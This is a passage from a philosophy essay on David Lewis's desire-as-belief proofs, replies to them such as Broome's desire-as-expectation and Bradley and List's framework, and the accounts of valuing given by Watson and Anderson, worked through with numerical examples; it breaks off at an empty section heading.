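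Replacing the equals sign with "roughly equals" doesn't help, because desire can be far above or far below belief. If you learn "*A* or not *Å*" instead, your belief that the appointment is good falls to 0.25, but your desire for it again stays at 0.4. Making desire proportional to belief also fails, since the ratio of desire to belief is 1 at the start, 0.7 if you learn the first piece of evidence and 1.6 if you learn the second.

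Allowing more than two levels of goodness does not help either, as Lewis showed in 1988. Suppose that V(*A*) is your average estimate of how good *A* is, with each possible degree weighted by your credence that *A* is good to that degree. The same steps show that this average must not change when you learn *A*. But learning "either *A* is true, or *A* is good to the highest degree" would normally raise the average without changing V(*A*). Wedgwood's rule for choosing between the forest and the concert hall uses an average of this kind. If we identified its results with Jeffrey's desirabilities, Lewis's argument would apply to them too.

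### Proofs from 1988 and 1995

The 1988 proof concerns evidence that does not make anyone certain. Suppose you half hear a remark through a door, and your credence in *E* changes without becoming 0 or 1. By a rule of Jeffrey's, your new credence in any proposition *X* is then

C_new(*X*) = C(*X* | *E*)C_new(*E*) + C(*X* | not *E*)C_new(not *E*).

Let *E* be the proposition that *A* and *Å* are not both true. Suppose that the remark lowers your credence in *E* from 0.8 to 0.6, and that Meane's getting the job has a value of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not. Your credence in *Å* then rises from 0.4 to 0.55, but the desirability of *A* rises from 0.4 to 0.64. They diverge because C(*Å*) changes linearly with your credence in *E*, whereas V(*A*) is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both change. The two can be equal at particular credences in *E*, but in general they can't be equal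 at all of them. Lewis later called this proof "needlessly complicated".

*Belief, Desire, and Revision* (Collins 1988), published directly after Lewis's paper in *Mind*, shows that a version of desire-as-belief without numbers, on which agents simply believe things or don't, conflicts with plausible rules for revising beliefs. So Lewis's result is not just a consequence of putting belief and desire on one numerical scale.

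*Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, a 1995 paper by Horacio Arló-Costa, Collins and Isaac Levi, shows roughly that an agent who satisfies the thesis must either have already made up her mind about the facts or not care how they turn out. We can reach much the same conclusion from the example. The last combination in the table must have a credence of zero. By independence, that credence is (1 − C(*A*)) × (1 − C(*Å*)), so you must be certain either that Meane will get the job or that it would be good. The only exception is when you are certain that it would *not* be good, because then learning "*A* or *Å*" wouldn't change your credence in *Å*. So if you don't know whether Meane will get the job, your desire for it must be exactly 0 or 1.

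Now suppose there is a third candidate, Okoro, and you think that any of the three might be appointed. Your desire for each appointment must be 0 or 1. If it is 1 for Meane and 0 for Neiss, then by Jeffrey's formula your desire that either Meane or Neiss be appointed lies strictly between 0 and 1. But you don't know whether one of them will be appointed, so this desire must also be 0 or 1. You can avoid this contradiction only by wanting all three appointments equally.

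Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek prove a stronger version of Lewis's 1996 result in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), but also suggest ways for an anti-Humean to escape it.

### Desire as conditional belief and desire by necessity

The 1996 proof splits desire-as-belief into two claims. One is that *A* and *Å* are independent, which learning can make false. The other is

V(*A*) = C(*Å* | *A*),

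which Lewis calls desire as conditional belief. This claim survives the proof. In the example, the desirability of *A* and your credence in *Å* given *A* are both 0.4 at the start, and both remain 0.4 after either piece of evidence in the table. After the half-heard remark, both are 0.64.

An anti-Humean might therefore retreat to this claim, but it differs from the one she wanted to make. Suppose you trust the committee, and your credence that Meane's appointment would be good is 0.4 now but would be 0.7 if you learned that the committee had made it. On the conditional thesis, your desire for the appointment is 0.7, because it depends on what you would believe if you received the news. In the story of Meane and Neiss, however, you act on what you already believe.

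Desire as conditional belief also has a surprising consequence. Let *w* be a completely specific possibility, which settles every question, including which things are good. The thesis implies that the desirability of *w* equals your credence that *w* is good, on the supposition that *w* is true. But *w* itself settles whether *w* is good, so this credence must be 1 or 0, whatever else you believe. Every rational agent must therefore assign the same values to the completely specific possibilities. If *G* is the proposition that one of the possibilities with value 1 is true, Jeffrey's formula gives

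V(*A*) = C(*G* | *A*).

On this view, which Lewis calls desire by necessity, every rational agent must have certain basic desires. Two rational agents can want Meane's appointment to different degrees only because they disagree about how likely it is to be part of a good possibility.

Lewis grants that desire by necessity is a form of anti-Humeanism, since it allows only one set of basic desires where Hume allowed any. But he thinks it is not the right form. The anti-Humean wanted beliefs about what is good to produce desires, or at least to bring desires with them. Under desire by necessity, the values of the completely specific possibilities are the same whatever the agent believes, so even someone who had never considered what is good would have to assign those values.

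This criticism is strongest if the possibilities differ only in ordinary facts, such as who gets the job. If they also differ in what is good, uncertainty about goodness is a kind of uncertainty about which possibility is actual. Suppose Ines assigns the forest's survival a value of 1 if great age gives trees merit and 0 if it doesn't. An argument that age gives no merit would then lower her desire for the forest's survival by changing her credences, even though the two values stay fixed. Anti-Humeans could reasonably think this is most of what they needed.

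The two theses are easy to confuse when goodness comes in degrees. Desire-as-belief then equates the agent's desire for *A* with the average of the degrees of goodness *A* might have, weighted by her present credences in them. Desire by necessity equates it with the average goodness of the specific ways *A* could be true, weighted by her credences on the supposition that *A* is true. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed the second thesis, calling it desire-as-expectation, and argued that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. That thesis may have problems too, since *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* proves that it can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

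### The reach of the proof

If Lewis's proof is sound, then except in trivial cases, no rational agent can satisfy V(*A*) = C(*Å*) for every proposition, with *Å* fixed in advance, and keep satisfying it whatever she learns. Desire and belief about goodness can still match at a given time, as they do at the start of the example, where both are 0.4. Williams calls the worry one of fragility, because a single piece of information can break the match.

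The proof also leaves open whether beliefs about what is good can require desires in some other way. If you are certain that Meane's appointment would be better than Neiss's, you might be rationally required to want it more, even if no formula connects every degree of belief with a degree of desire. Lewis claimed only to defend Humeanism "against one sort of opponent". His proof doesn't show that your cold desire to hire the best candidate existed before your belief that it would be good to hire Meane. If the belief gave rise to the desire, the two could still differ in degree.

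Michael Smith agrees with Lewis that beliefs move us to act only with the help of desires, but he allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. Someone with Smith's view could accept desire-as-belief, but no essential part of Smith's theory of motivation depends on it.

The proof would still be a problem for many people who think some things really are good. Graham Oddie suggests that, on their view, an ideal agent would have true beliefs about what is good and would want each thing exactly as much as she believed it to be good. If Lewis is right, nobody can keep their desires matched to their beliefs in this way while also learning from evidence as decision theory requires. Oddie, who rejects the proof, says a sound version would come as close as any argument could to reducing realism about value to absurdity.

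But the algebra does not depend on *Å* being about objective goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a subjectivist can read *Å* as the proposition that *A* would satisfy the agent's considered desires. Suppose Ines is unsure whether the forest's survival would satisfy hers. If she is rational, it seems she should desire its survival more as she becomes more confident that it would. If the strength of her desire must equal her degree of confidence, Lewis's proof applies to her too, unless the subjectivist can show that a rational agent is never uncertain about what would satisfy her considered desires.

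## Replies to Lewis, and desire as expected goodness

If Lewis's proof threatens subjectivists as well as realists, it may threaten almost everyone. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller argues that every plausible theory of practical rationality tells people to do what they believe to be best. The theories differ only over what makes an option best. For an egoist, the best option is the one that is best for her, and for a decision theorist, it is the one with the highest expected utility. Piller concludes that a sound proof would refute all these theories, including the one Lewis favoured. This conclusion exaggerates the danger, because people can do what they believe to be best without matching their degrees of desire to their degrees of belief. But Piller's argument is a good reason to check the proof's premises, several of which critics have attacked.

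### Desirability and news

One premise is that learning *A* does not change the desirability of *A*. Bradley and Stefánsson call this Invariance, and argue that it contradicts the theory of Jeffrey's that Lewis was using. Consider a tautology such as "*B* or not *B*", which is true whatever happens. By Jeffrey's formula,

V(*B* or not *B*) = V(*B*)C(*B*) + V(not *B*)C(not *B*).

On the standard interpretation, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. A tautology is not news, so Jeffrey gave it a desirability of 0 whatever else the agent believes. Suppose your credence in *B* is 0.5, and *B* scores 10 and not-*B* scores −10. If your credence rises to 0.9 and the gap between the two scores remains 20, *B* scores 2 and not-*B* scores −18, because the average weighted by credence must still be 0. As you become certain of *B*, its desirability approaches 0.

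This fits some ordinary attitudes. You are almost certain to survive the day, so news that you will would hardly cheer you up, but news that you won't would be devastating. Economists often measure how much people want something by what they would give up to get it, and nobody would give up anything to get what they are sure they already have. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not yet have.

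Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a completely specific possibility already includes the facts about what is good. He must therefore value highly the possibility that pain is the only good thing and that we are all about to suffer terribly for ever, although he thinks that pain is no good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument requires a very strange kind of proposition. Lewis's thesis applies to every proposition, including completely specific ones, so each completely specific proposition would have to settle whether it would itself be good. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without believing that there are propositions that settle their own goodness.

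But Lewis could keep Jeffrey's formula and reject his choice of zero. Suppose we give *B* a fixed value of 20 and not-*B* a fixed value of 0, and let the tautology's value change:

| Your credence in *B* | With Jeffrey's zero | With fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | *B* 10, not-*B* −10, tautology 0 | *B* 20, not-*B* 0, tautology 10 |
| 0.9 | *B* 2, not-*B* −18, tautology 0 | *B* 20, not-*B* 0, tautology 18 |

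At any one time, both scales rank everything the same way. On the fixed scale, Invariance is true, and the tautology's value rises because you now expect things to go better. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this way of using Jeffrey's theory but regard it as non-standard and don't pursue it.

An anti-Humean has a reason to prefer the fixed scale. Suppose Ines learns that the forest has survived. On Jeffrey's scale, the desirability of its survival drops to that of a tautology. If desire-as-belief is true, her credence that its survival is good must drop too, even though its survival is no less good for having happened. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the ranking of possible worlds stays the same and only the numbers change. That is a fair answer if the numbers are amounts of goodness, which have an arbitrary zero. It is less convincing for Lewis's simple thesis, where the number is Ines's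 *credence* that something is good, because we can't choose a new zero for credences. Bradley and Stefánsson have shown that the proof depends on a choice of scale, but a defender of simple desire-as-belief would be unwise to rely on this.

### Goodness that depends on the agent

Hájek and Pettit propose dropping Lewis's assumption that *Å* is the same proposition for every agent. In their version of the thesis, for every credence function C and value function V that an agent might have, and every *A*, there is a proposition *Å* such that V(*A*) = C(*Å*). The word "good" is then *indexical*, like "here" or "my", because what it picks out depends on who uses it.

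In the example of Meane's appointment, learning "*A* or *Å*" raised your credence in *Å* from 0.4 to 0.57, while the desirability of *A* stayed at 0.4. If that information also changes which proposition "Meane's appointment is good" expresses, your credence in the new proposition could still be 0.4. The proofs against desire-as-belief then don't apply, because they all keep *Å* fixed while the agent's credences change.

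Lewis anticipated this reply and wrote that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". Whatever the strength of your desire for *A*, there is usually some proposition that you believe to exactly that degree, but this match has nothing to do with goodness. If your desire is 0.4, the proposition might be that a ball drawn from an urn of a hundred balls, forty of them red, will be red.

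Hájek and Pettit therefore look for theories of value on which the proposition shifts for a reason. On the view G. E. Moore called subjectivism, when Ines says that the forest's survival is good, she expresses the belief that she approves of it. If her attitudes change, the conditions for her sentence to be true change too. The usual objection is that this makes disagreement impossible. If Ines calls the forest's survival good and a property developer denies it, she reports her approval and he reports his lack of it, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people may assume their minds work in much the same way, so a difference in approval is a sign that someone has formed an attitude badly. Ines and the developer could then discuss whose attitude that is. But her belief that the forest's survival is good would still be a belief about herself, and most anti-Humeans wanted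 her desire to respond to something in the forest.

"Right" may be a better candidate than "good". A consequentialist thinks the right option is the one that best promotes what is good, but can still hold that rightness depends on the agent's credences while goodness is the same for everyone. If Ines has good reason to believe that her money will help the forest, giving it may be right for her, even if an unnoticed fungus is about to kill the trees. Non-consequentialists can say something similar. Someone who thinks Ines must not harm anyone herself, whatever the overall results, still has to tell her what to do when she isn't sure which of her acts would be harmful.

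I do not think this gives desire-as-belief what it needs, however.

Suppose Ines knows her own credences and can do the arithmetic. She can then be certain that giving has the higher expected goodness, even if only by one unit, so her credence that giving is right would be 1 although her preference for it is slight. The proofs don't refute a thesis about rightness, but it is hard to see how degrees of belief in rightness could match degrees of desire. Hájek and Pettit also suggest that their reply may be consistent with the spirit of Hume. They think he wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world independent of desire, not from beliefs about how desires are formed.

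Piller lets goodness change without tying it to anyone's attitudes. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1-in-200 chance of winning £1,000. Before the draw, you are certain that it is worth £5. After the organisers declare it the winner, you are certain that it is worth £1,000. If "the ticket is worth £1,000" were a fixed proposition, your credence in it would have gone from 0 to 1, which the usual rule for learning never allows. Piller explains the change by treating degrees of goodness as expectations. The draw changed the ticket's expected value, and so changed what your belief was about. On this view even an objective kind of value depends on probabilities. But "worth" can also be used in a sense in which the ticket was worth £1,000 all along and nobody knew. In that sense the proposition stays fixed, and Lewis's argument applies to it.

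### Causes, conditionals and evidence

*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* gives an anti-Humean three possible replies to Lewis's proof. She can measure desire by causal decision theory, say that the proof applies only to hyper-idealised agents, or deny that decision theory can express her view. The first reply has attracted the most discussion. Jeffrey's formula weights each possibility by how likely it is given that *A* is true, whereas causal decision theory weights it by how likely it *would* be if *A* were true. Learning *A* can change the causal weights, so the desirability of *A* may change too, and Lewis's proof fails.

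Williams argues that Lewis's proof can be repeated within two of the main formulations of causal decision theory. One of them weights results by their chances given the act. If an agent knows these chances, the weights obey the same laws as ordinary conditional probabilities, so we can repeat Lewis's algebra with chances in place of credences.

A third formulation, which uses the agent's credence in conditionals such as "if I did this, that would happen", does avoid the problem, but Williams thinks it leads to terrible choices. Suppose the devil offers you a game in which he flips a fair coin a billion times. If every flip lands heads, you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse to play, you get one sweet. On some leading theories of conditionals, it is simply true that if you played, the coin wouldn't land heads every time. Hell then gets no weight in the calculation,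 and you should play, even though you know there is a chance of going to hell. Williams admits that this result depends on which theory of conditionals is correct, but expects similar problems whenever credences in conditionals differ from the chances.

Williams prefers to question whether an agent can learn just any proposition. Perhaps nobody ever learns only "*A* or *Å*". You would at least also learn that somebody told you so, and this might change your views about what is good. But it is not obvious why the extra information should always restore the match between belief and desire.

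Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, accepts Invariance and attacks the assumption that *A* and *Å* are logically independent. Let *H* be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good for *H* to be true and trivially not good for it to be false, so desire-as-belief gives *H* a desirability of 1 and not-*H* a desirability of 0. Campbell then uses Jeffrey's formula to derive V(*A*) = C(*H* | *A*), and hence

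C(*Å*) = C(*H* | *A*).

If this is right, a credence in *Å* is a conditional credence that already supposes *A* is true. Supposing *A* again makes no difference, so no evidence can make C(*Å*) differ from C(*Å* | *A*).

*Å* would have to be a proposition whose credence always equals a conditional credence, but Lewis argued in his work on "if" sentences that no proposition can do this except in trivial cases. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument from the one in Lewis's papers on desire, and that philosophers dispute the earlier results. Both points are fair, but they don't show that desire-as-belief is true. If Campbell's derivation works, the thesis needs propositions that may not exist.

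Campbell also mentions critics, including Ruth Weintraub and Daskal, who think that desire-as-belief was never a plausible form of anti-Humeanism and that the proof does not refute better forms. There is a simple reason to accept the first claim.

### Two friends overboard

Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are sailing with your friends Ann and Bob when both fall overboard. You care about them equally. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and almost certain that saving Bob would be good. But you find saving both about twice as desirable as saving only one.

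Lewis's simple thesis implies that these attitudes cannot all be rational. Your credence that saving both would be good must be about twice your credence that saving Ann would be good. Since no credence can exceed 1, your credence that saving Ann would be good can be at most about 0.5. With six friends in the water, your credence that saving any particular one would be good could be at most about 1/6.

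Desire-as-belief gives "twice as desirable" a meaning by fixing the zero of the utility function, which is otherwise arbitrary, at the desirability of what is certainly not good. If it is certain that losing both friends would not be good, then saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann if and only if you are indifferent between saving Ann for sure and an even chance of saving both or neither.

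A defender of the thesis could instead say that saving both should be only slightly more desirable than saving one. Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 that saving Ann would be good and 0.95 that saving both would be. You would have to prefer saving Ann for certain to a gamble with a 94 per cent chance of saving both and a 6 per cent chance of losing both, since 0.94 × 0.95 is slightly less than 0.9. A very cautious person might have that preference, but it is hard to believe that rationality requires it.

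The example does not depend on Invariance, or on whether we measure desire by Jeffrey's theory or by causal decision theory. As with the box of socks, being sure that something is good does not settle how good it is. To represent your attitude to saving both friends, we need degrees of goodness.

### Desire as expectation

Broome's thesis of desire-as-expectation provides them. Let *G*ᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*. In the notation of Bradley and Stefánsson, who write P for credence, the thesis is that for any *A* and any rational agent,

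V(*A*) = Σᵢ *i* · P(*G*ᵢ | *A*).

The formula averages the degrees of goodness the world might have, supposing *A* is true. If the world is good to degree 0 when both friends drown, 1 when one survives and 2 when both do, then saving both is twice as desirable as saving only one, even if you are certain that each rescue would be good.

Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's if the desirability of each completely specific world equals its goodness. Every world in which *A* and *G*ᵢ are both true then has a desirability of *i*, so the desirability of "*A* and *G*ᵢ" is also *i*. Putting these values into Jeffrey's formula gives Broome's. The thesis is therefore consistent with decision theory, and its only substantive claim is that desires for whole worlds match their goodness.

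The form of desire-as-belief that allows for degrees uses a different average. If *Å*ᵢ is the proposition that *A* is good to degree *i*, this generalised form is

V(*A*) = Σᵢ *i* · P(*Å*ᵢ).

The two formulas agree if P(*Å*ᵢ) always equals P(*G*ᵢ | *A*), but that again requires a proposition whose credence always equals a conditional credence. Broome therefore resists identifying them, saying, as Piller quotes him, that "an expectation is not a belief". On Broome's view, Ines's desire to give depends on many credences about how good the world would be, and she need not believe any single proposition to the same degree that she desires to give.

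Broome's formula leaves out something anti-Humeans might want. Williams points out that it uses only judgments about complete outcomes, whereas people are also moved by beliefs such as the belief that it would be good to give this money to charity. Broome could reply that to believe this is to expect a better world if one gives than if one doesn't. But then the belief is a pattern in one's credences rather than a credence in a single proposition.

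Whether the formula survives learning depends on the scale. If each world has a fixed degree of goodness, learning *A* does not change P(*G*ᵢ | *A*), so the formula implies Invariance. This is consistent if worlds also have fixed desirabilities. With Jeffrey's zero, however, the desirability of *A* changes when you learn *A*, and the formula would fail. Bradley and Stefánsson keep Jeffrey's zero and let the contents of the goodness levels change instead. Their version is

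V(*A*) = Σᵢ *i* · P(*G*ᵢ(V) | *A*),

where *G*ᵢ(V) is the set of worlds to which V currently assigns *i*. In the earlier example, if all the worlds where *B* is true are equally desirable, they are at level 10 when your credence in *B* is 0.5 and at level 2 when it is 0.9. Letting the levels move also allows Bradley and Stefánsson to accept the generalised form of desire-as-belief, since Lewis's results about conditionals assume fixed propositions.

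If the levels can move, the formula excludes very little. Suppose Ines takes the pill that ends her care for the forest. Her desirabilities for worlds with the forest fall, and those worlds move to lower levels, so the formula still holds for her. If the levels were fixed, her desires would no longer match the goodness of those worlds. Bradley and Stefánsson say that an anti-Humean can accept their version and add that the levels move because the agent's beliefs about value have changed. But the formula doesn't include this addition, so it doesn't distinguish a change of desire caused by an argument from one caused by a pill.

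### Factual and evaluative worlds

To represent an argument about what is good, we need to describe worlds so that Ines can be uncertain about their value as well as about the facts. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, treat each possible world as a pair. One part specifies all the non-evaluative facts, such as how old the trees are and whether they burn, and the other specifies all the evaluative facts, such as whether great age gives a tree merit.

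Many philosophers think that the facts fix what is good, so that two worlds with the same trees could not differ in how much the trees merit. But Ines doesn't know which theory of value is correct. She can be certain that the trees are eight hundred years old and still be unsure whether that matters, so both pairs are possible for all she knows.

Bradley and List then assume that her credences about facts and values are independent. If *f* is the factual part of a world and *e* the evaluative part, the condition is

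P(*f*, *e*) = P(*f*) × P(*e*).

Learning a purely factual proposition then leaves her beliefs about value unchanged. So if *A* is purely factual and "*A* is desirable" is purely evaluative, learning *A* doesn't change her credence that *A* is desirable. Desire-as-belief and Invariance are therefore both true, and stay true whatever facts she learns. The evidence that caused the problem in Lewis's proof, "*A* or *Å*", is partly factual and partly evaluative, so this result doesn't cover it.

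The result applies most naturally to completely specific descriptions of the facts. Whether the forest's survival would be desirable depends on how it survives, and perhaps on who suffers for it, so a claim about the value of its survival is partly a claim about facts. Bradley and List therefore think the least objectionable form of desire-as-belief is one restricted to complete factual descriptions.

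Independence is also a strong condition, and it fails if you trust the committee that appoints Meane. Bradley and List accept that such cases occur. They agree with Lewis that three claims are inconsistent: (1) desire always matches belief about desirability, (2) learning that something is true never changes one's desire for it, and (3) what is true is sometimes correlated with what is desirable. A Humean can reject the first. A believer in desire-as-belief can reject the third, which fails in Bradley and List's construction, or accept it and reject the second.

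They defend rejecting the second with the example of an athlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump. She prefers worlds in which the standards of athletic excellence favour jumping, but she might prefer worlds in which they favour sprinting if she learned that she would sprint well. Similarly, if Ines has given her money and the forest will probably survive, she has reason to hope that great age gives trees merit, because the world will probably be better if it does. If the forest has already burned down, she has no such reason. These examples show that the facts can affect which evaluative claims we hope are true. They don't show that the value of any complete pair changes, so someone who gives each pair a fixed value can accept the examples and keep Invariance.

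### The worth of learning what is good

Now suppose Ines thinks it equally likely that great age gives trees merit and that it doesn't. The forest's survival is worth 160 if it does and 40 if it doesn't. The holiday is worth 30 either way, and neither of her options is evidence for either hypothesis.

If she gives, the forest survives with probability 0.6. The world then has a 0.3 probability of being good to degree 160, a 0.3 probability of being good to degree 40, and a 0.4 probability of being good to degree 0. Broome's formula gives 0.3 × 160 + 0.3 × 40 = 60. The same calculation gives 50 for the holiday. She would have the same scores, and so make the same choice, if she were certain that the forest's survival was worth 100.

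The difference appears if she can learn which hypothesis is true before she chooses, for example from someone who has a conclusive argument.

| | Forest worth 160 | Forest worth 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 96 | 24 | 60 |
| Holiday | 62 | 38 | 50 |
| Best option once she knows | 96 | 38 | 67 |

If she learns that the forest is worth 160, she gives and expects 96. If she learns that it is worth 40, she goes on holiday and expects 38. Before she hears which, she expects 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 38 = 67, which is 7 more than the 60 she expects from choosing now. She should therefore be willing to give up anything worth less than 7 to find out. An agent who is certain that the forest is worth 100 expects 60 either way, so she should give up nothing.

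The answer is valuable only because it might change what she does. Giving raises the forest's chances by 0.4, so it beats a holiday worth 30 whenever the forest is worth more than 75. If she thought the forest equally likely to be worth 110 or 90, her average would again be 100, but she would give either way, so learning the truth would be worth nothing to her.

These sums assume that one unit of goodness is the same amount on both hypotheses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not guarantee this, because it leaves the unit of each scale arbitrary. Suppose we multiply all the numbers on the second hypothesis by ten, so that the forest is worth 400 on it and the holiday 300. Giving now averages 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 240 = 168, and the holiday averages 0.5 × 62 + 0.5 × 380 = 221, so Ines should go on holiday. In her case, the hypotheses disagree only about trees, so a natural way to fix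 the scale is to require the holiday to be worth the same on both. This would not work for two theories that disagreed about the value of everything, because there would be no shared value to hold constant.

### Why Humeans can accept the formula

Ines's doubts can therefore affect her preferences, if we include her preferences about what to learn. Tomás thinks his wish to save the forest is a quirk, so he has no question about the forest's merit that he wants answered before he chooses, and he would pay nothing for the argument. But a version of Ines who is certain that the forest's survival is worth 100 would also pay nothing. So a willingness to pay distinguishes people who are unsure from people who aren't, rather than people who value the forest from people who merely want it to survive.

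It also doesn't show what they are unsure about. Someone might care about the forest to degree 160 if lynxes live there and 40 if they don't. She would pay as much as Ines, but to learn whether lynxes live there. A subjectivist might be unsure how far the forest's survival would satisfy her considered desires, and pay the same amount to find out.

This is why Broome can recommend the formula to both Humeans and anti-Humeans. Humeans think the goodness of a world is "ultimately determined by people's desires", as Bradley and Stefánsson quote Broome, and anti-Humeans deny this. A Humean can use the number 160 for how much a world satisfies the desires that matter, an anti-Humean can use it for how good the world is regardless of what anyone wants, and both will get the same result from the formula.

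So if we interpret the formula's levels as degrees of goodness that don't depend on Ines's desires, it can represent her beliefs about value and their effect on her choices, which a bare utility function can't. But to value the forest is to care about it *because* one takes it to merit the care, and the formula only equates desire with expected goodness, without showing whether one depends on the other. Suppose Ines wants the forest to survive because she has judged it to be good, while her neighbour first wanted it to survive and then convinced himself that it was good enough to justify the strength of his desire. Both could satisfy the formula at every moment. But an argument that changed Ines's judgment would change her desire, whereas her neighbour would keep his desire and look for another argument to support it.

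## Valuing as more than ranking outcomes

Ines wants the forest to survive because she judges it to be good, whereas her neighbour's judgment depends on his desire. Watson thinks that some desires do not depend on judgment at all, and that a person can act on such a desire against her judgment. If he is right, a utility function inferred from someone's choices may represent what motivates her rather than what she values.

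### What moves people and what they value

Watson distinguishes between a person's valuational and motivational systems. Her valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs and estimates of probability, lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. The systems must overlap, because we would doubt that she held a value if it never inclined her to act. But she may want something she sees no value in, or want one thing more strongly than another that she values more.

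Besides the squash player who wants to hit his opponent, Watson describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She places no value on drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. People can also have lasting desires for things they don't value. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and contrasts him with a celibate who sees some value in sex but more in abstinence. Both may abstain for life, but only the celibate thinks he is giving up something of value.

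Upbringing can also produce desires that outlast the judgments behind them. Watson gives the example of a person who has learned to think that divorce is always wrong, and who remains averse to it after she stops seeing any justification for her marriage. When she thinks calmly, she might give leaving a value of 50 and staying a value of 20, yet stay every time she could leave because of her aversion. A utility function that fits her choices must give staying the higher number. It would predict her future choices well, but anyone who read it as a record of her values would wrongly conclude that she thinks her marriage worth keeping.

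A decision theorist can reply that we should infer Ruth's utilities from her considered judgments instead of her choices. Watson himself identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. He says that people who have values rank states of affairs "in terms of worth". We could therefore ask Ruth which of two lotteries she judges better, and if her answers obey the axioms, the representation theorem gives us a utility function for them.

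This answers Watson's examples, but it makes utilities harder to determine. Valuing something partly consists in being disposed to pursue it, so Watson doubts that we can tell valuing from desiring by watching behaviour. Asking people what they value isn't enough either, because some desires affect what people judge to be good while the desires last. A man with such a desire sincerely says that its object is worth pursuing whether or not he wants it, and the next day he regrets having said so. Many people also have no worked-out conception of a good life to report.

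The new utility function also has to reflect appetites. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and most would think they had lost something if they lived on tasteless capsules and never felt hungry again. So in their considered judgment, having the appetite has some value, as does satisfying it.

Another suggestion is that Ruth's values are among her desires about her own desires. Harry Frankfurt held that a person identifies with a desire when she wants it to be the one that moves her, and in 1989 David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this view, Ruth values leaving because she wants to want it, and she need not judge that leaving is good. Watson objects that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. Adding it to Ruth's conflict gives her one more competing desire without showing why any one of them should represent her standpoint. Bribes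 raise a further problem. If Tomás's uncle promised to leave him a house on condition that he came to care about forests, Tomás would want to want the forest to survive, but he would value the house rather than the forest's survival.

### Anderson's theory

Watson's valuational system is still a ranking of states of affairs, so a utility function could in principle represent it. Anderson (1995), in *Value in Ethics and Economics*, gives an account of valuing that no ranking could represent. Her argument has four main premises:

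- To value something is to have a complex of positive attitudes towards it, with its own standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct.
- Goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. Some call for love, others for respect or admiration, and others only for use.
- The things we value first are persons, animals and objects. Most states of affairs matter only because these do.
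- A rational act adequately expresses attitudes that it makes sense to have.

Anderson supports the first premise with the example of parents. Parents who love their children are happy when the children succeed and alarmed when they are hurt, notice what they need, and take their welfare seriously when making plans. A father who ranked every outcome as loving parents do, but felt nothing when his daughter was in danger, would not love her.

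Judging that something is good is also different from valuing it, and either can occur without the other. In one of Anderson's examples, a woman laughs at a racist joke and is embarrassed because she judges that it did not merit laughter. In another, someone judges a joke to be funny but is too depressed to laugh. These examples are a problem for the proposal to infer utilities from considered judgments. Ruth's calm answers show what she thinks is worth valuing, but she may not value it.

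Anderson also questions whether valuing something requires seeing it as meriting care. Parents can love a newborn without thinking that she has met any standard. They may rave about her having her father's eyes, but they do not think the eyes merit raving, and their love does not depend on them. Anderson still thinks such love is appropriate. If being someone's parent is enough to make the care appropriate, we can still say that valuing involves seeing the care as merited. But then the care may be grounded in a relationship rather than in any good quality of the child.

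The second premise starts from the experience that people find a dessert delectable, a soccer match exhilarating and a revolution liberating, but rarely find anything just good. Anderson argues that we need many standards of value to make sense of these different responses, because what delights us is not generally what deserves our respect. With only a single scale, we could no longer explain to ourselves why we feel awe at one thing and amusement at another. The premise can hold even if goods are comparable. A town that could say exactly how much better a forest is than a concert hall would still need to know how to treat each of them.

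*Making Sense of Value*, Adrian Piper's (1996) critical essay on Anderson's book, includes some of Anderson's evidence for the third premise. A woman cherishes an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it to her. If the two became enemies, it would make sense for her to stop cherishing it, even though the bracelet had not changed. Her wish that the bracelet be safe depended on her caring about her friend. Similarly, Anderson would say that Ines wants the forest to survive because she cares about the forest. This affects which trades she should accept. Someone whose basic concern was that old forests should exist would gladly lose this one to save two others of the same age, but Ines might refuse.

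A utility function can represent her refusal if its outcomes mention this particular forest. Decision theorists can then accept the third premise and treat outcomes as a way of modelling concern for things. Miles Tucker, in *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, similarly argues that abstract states of affairs can model concrete goods, such as lives and projects, but that we should not confuse the two. He does not side with Anderson, because he thinks that concrete states of affairs, or facts, have intrinsic value. Ben Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, doubts that there is a single dispute, because he thinks that philosophers who find intrinsic value in states of affairs and those who find it in persons are using different concepts.

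So the third premise is less of a problem for expected utility theory than it might seem. A person can believe that forests and people matter first and still think the right response is to bring about the outcomes that are best for them. Anderson needs the fourth premise to rule this out.

That premise rests on her notion of an ideal, a conception of the kind of person one ought to be. A connoisseur of painting, for example, aspires to notice subtle qualities in pictures and to be appalled when someone damages a great one. Ideals separate what Anderson calls strongly valued goods from weakly valued ones. Someone who stops caring about physical comfort may think herself a little odd, but she will think herself contemptible if she stops caring about integrity. She may still want comfort more than integrity on a cold night, so the distinction doesn't depend on how strongly she wants each one.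 Ines and Tomás differ in the same way. Both assign 100 to the forest's survival, but only Ines would think less of herself if she stopped caring about it.

### Reverence and use

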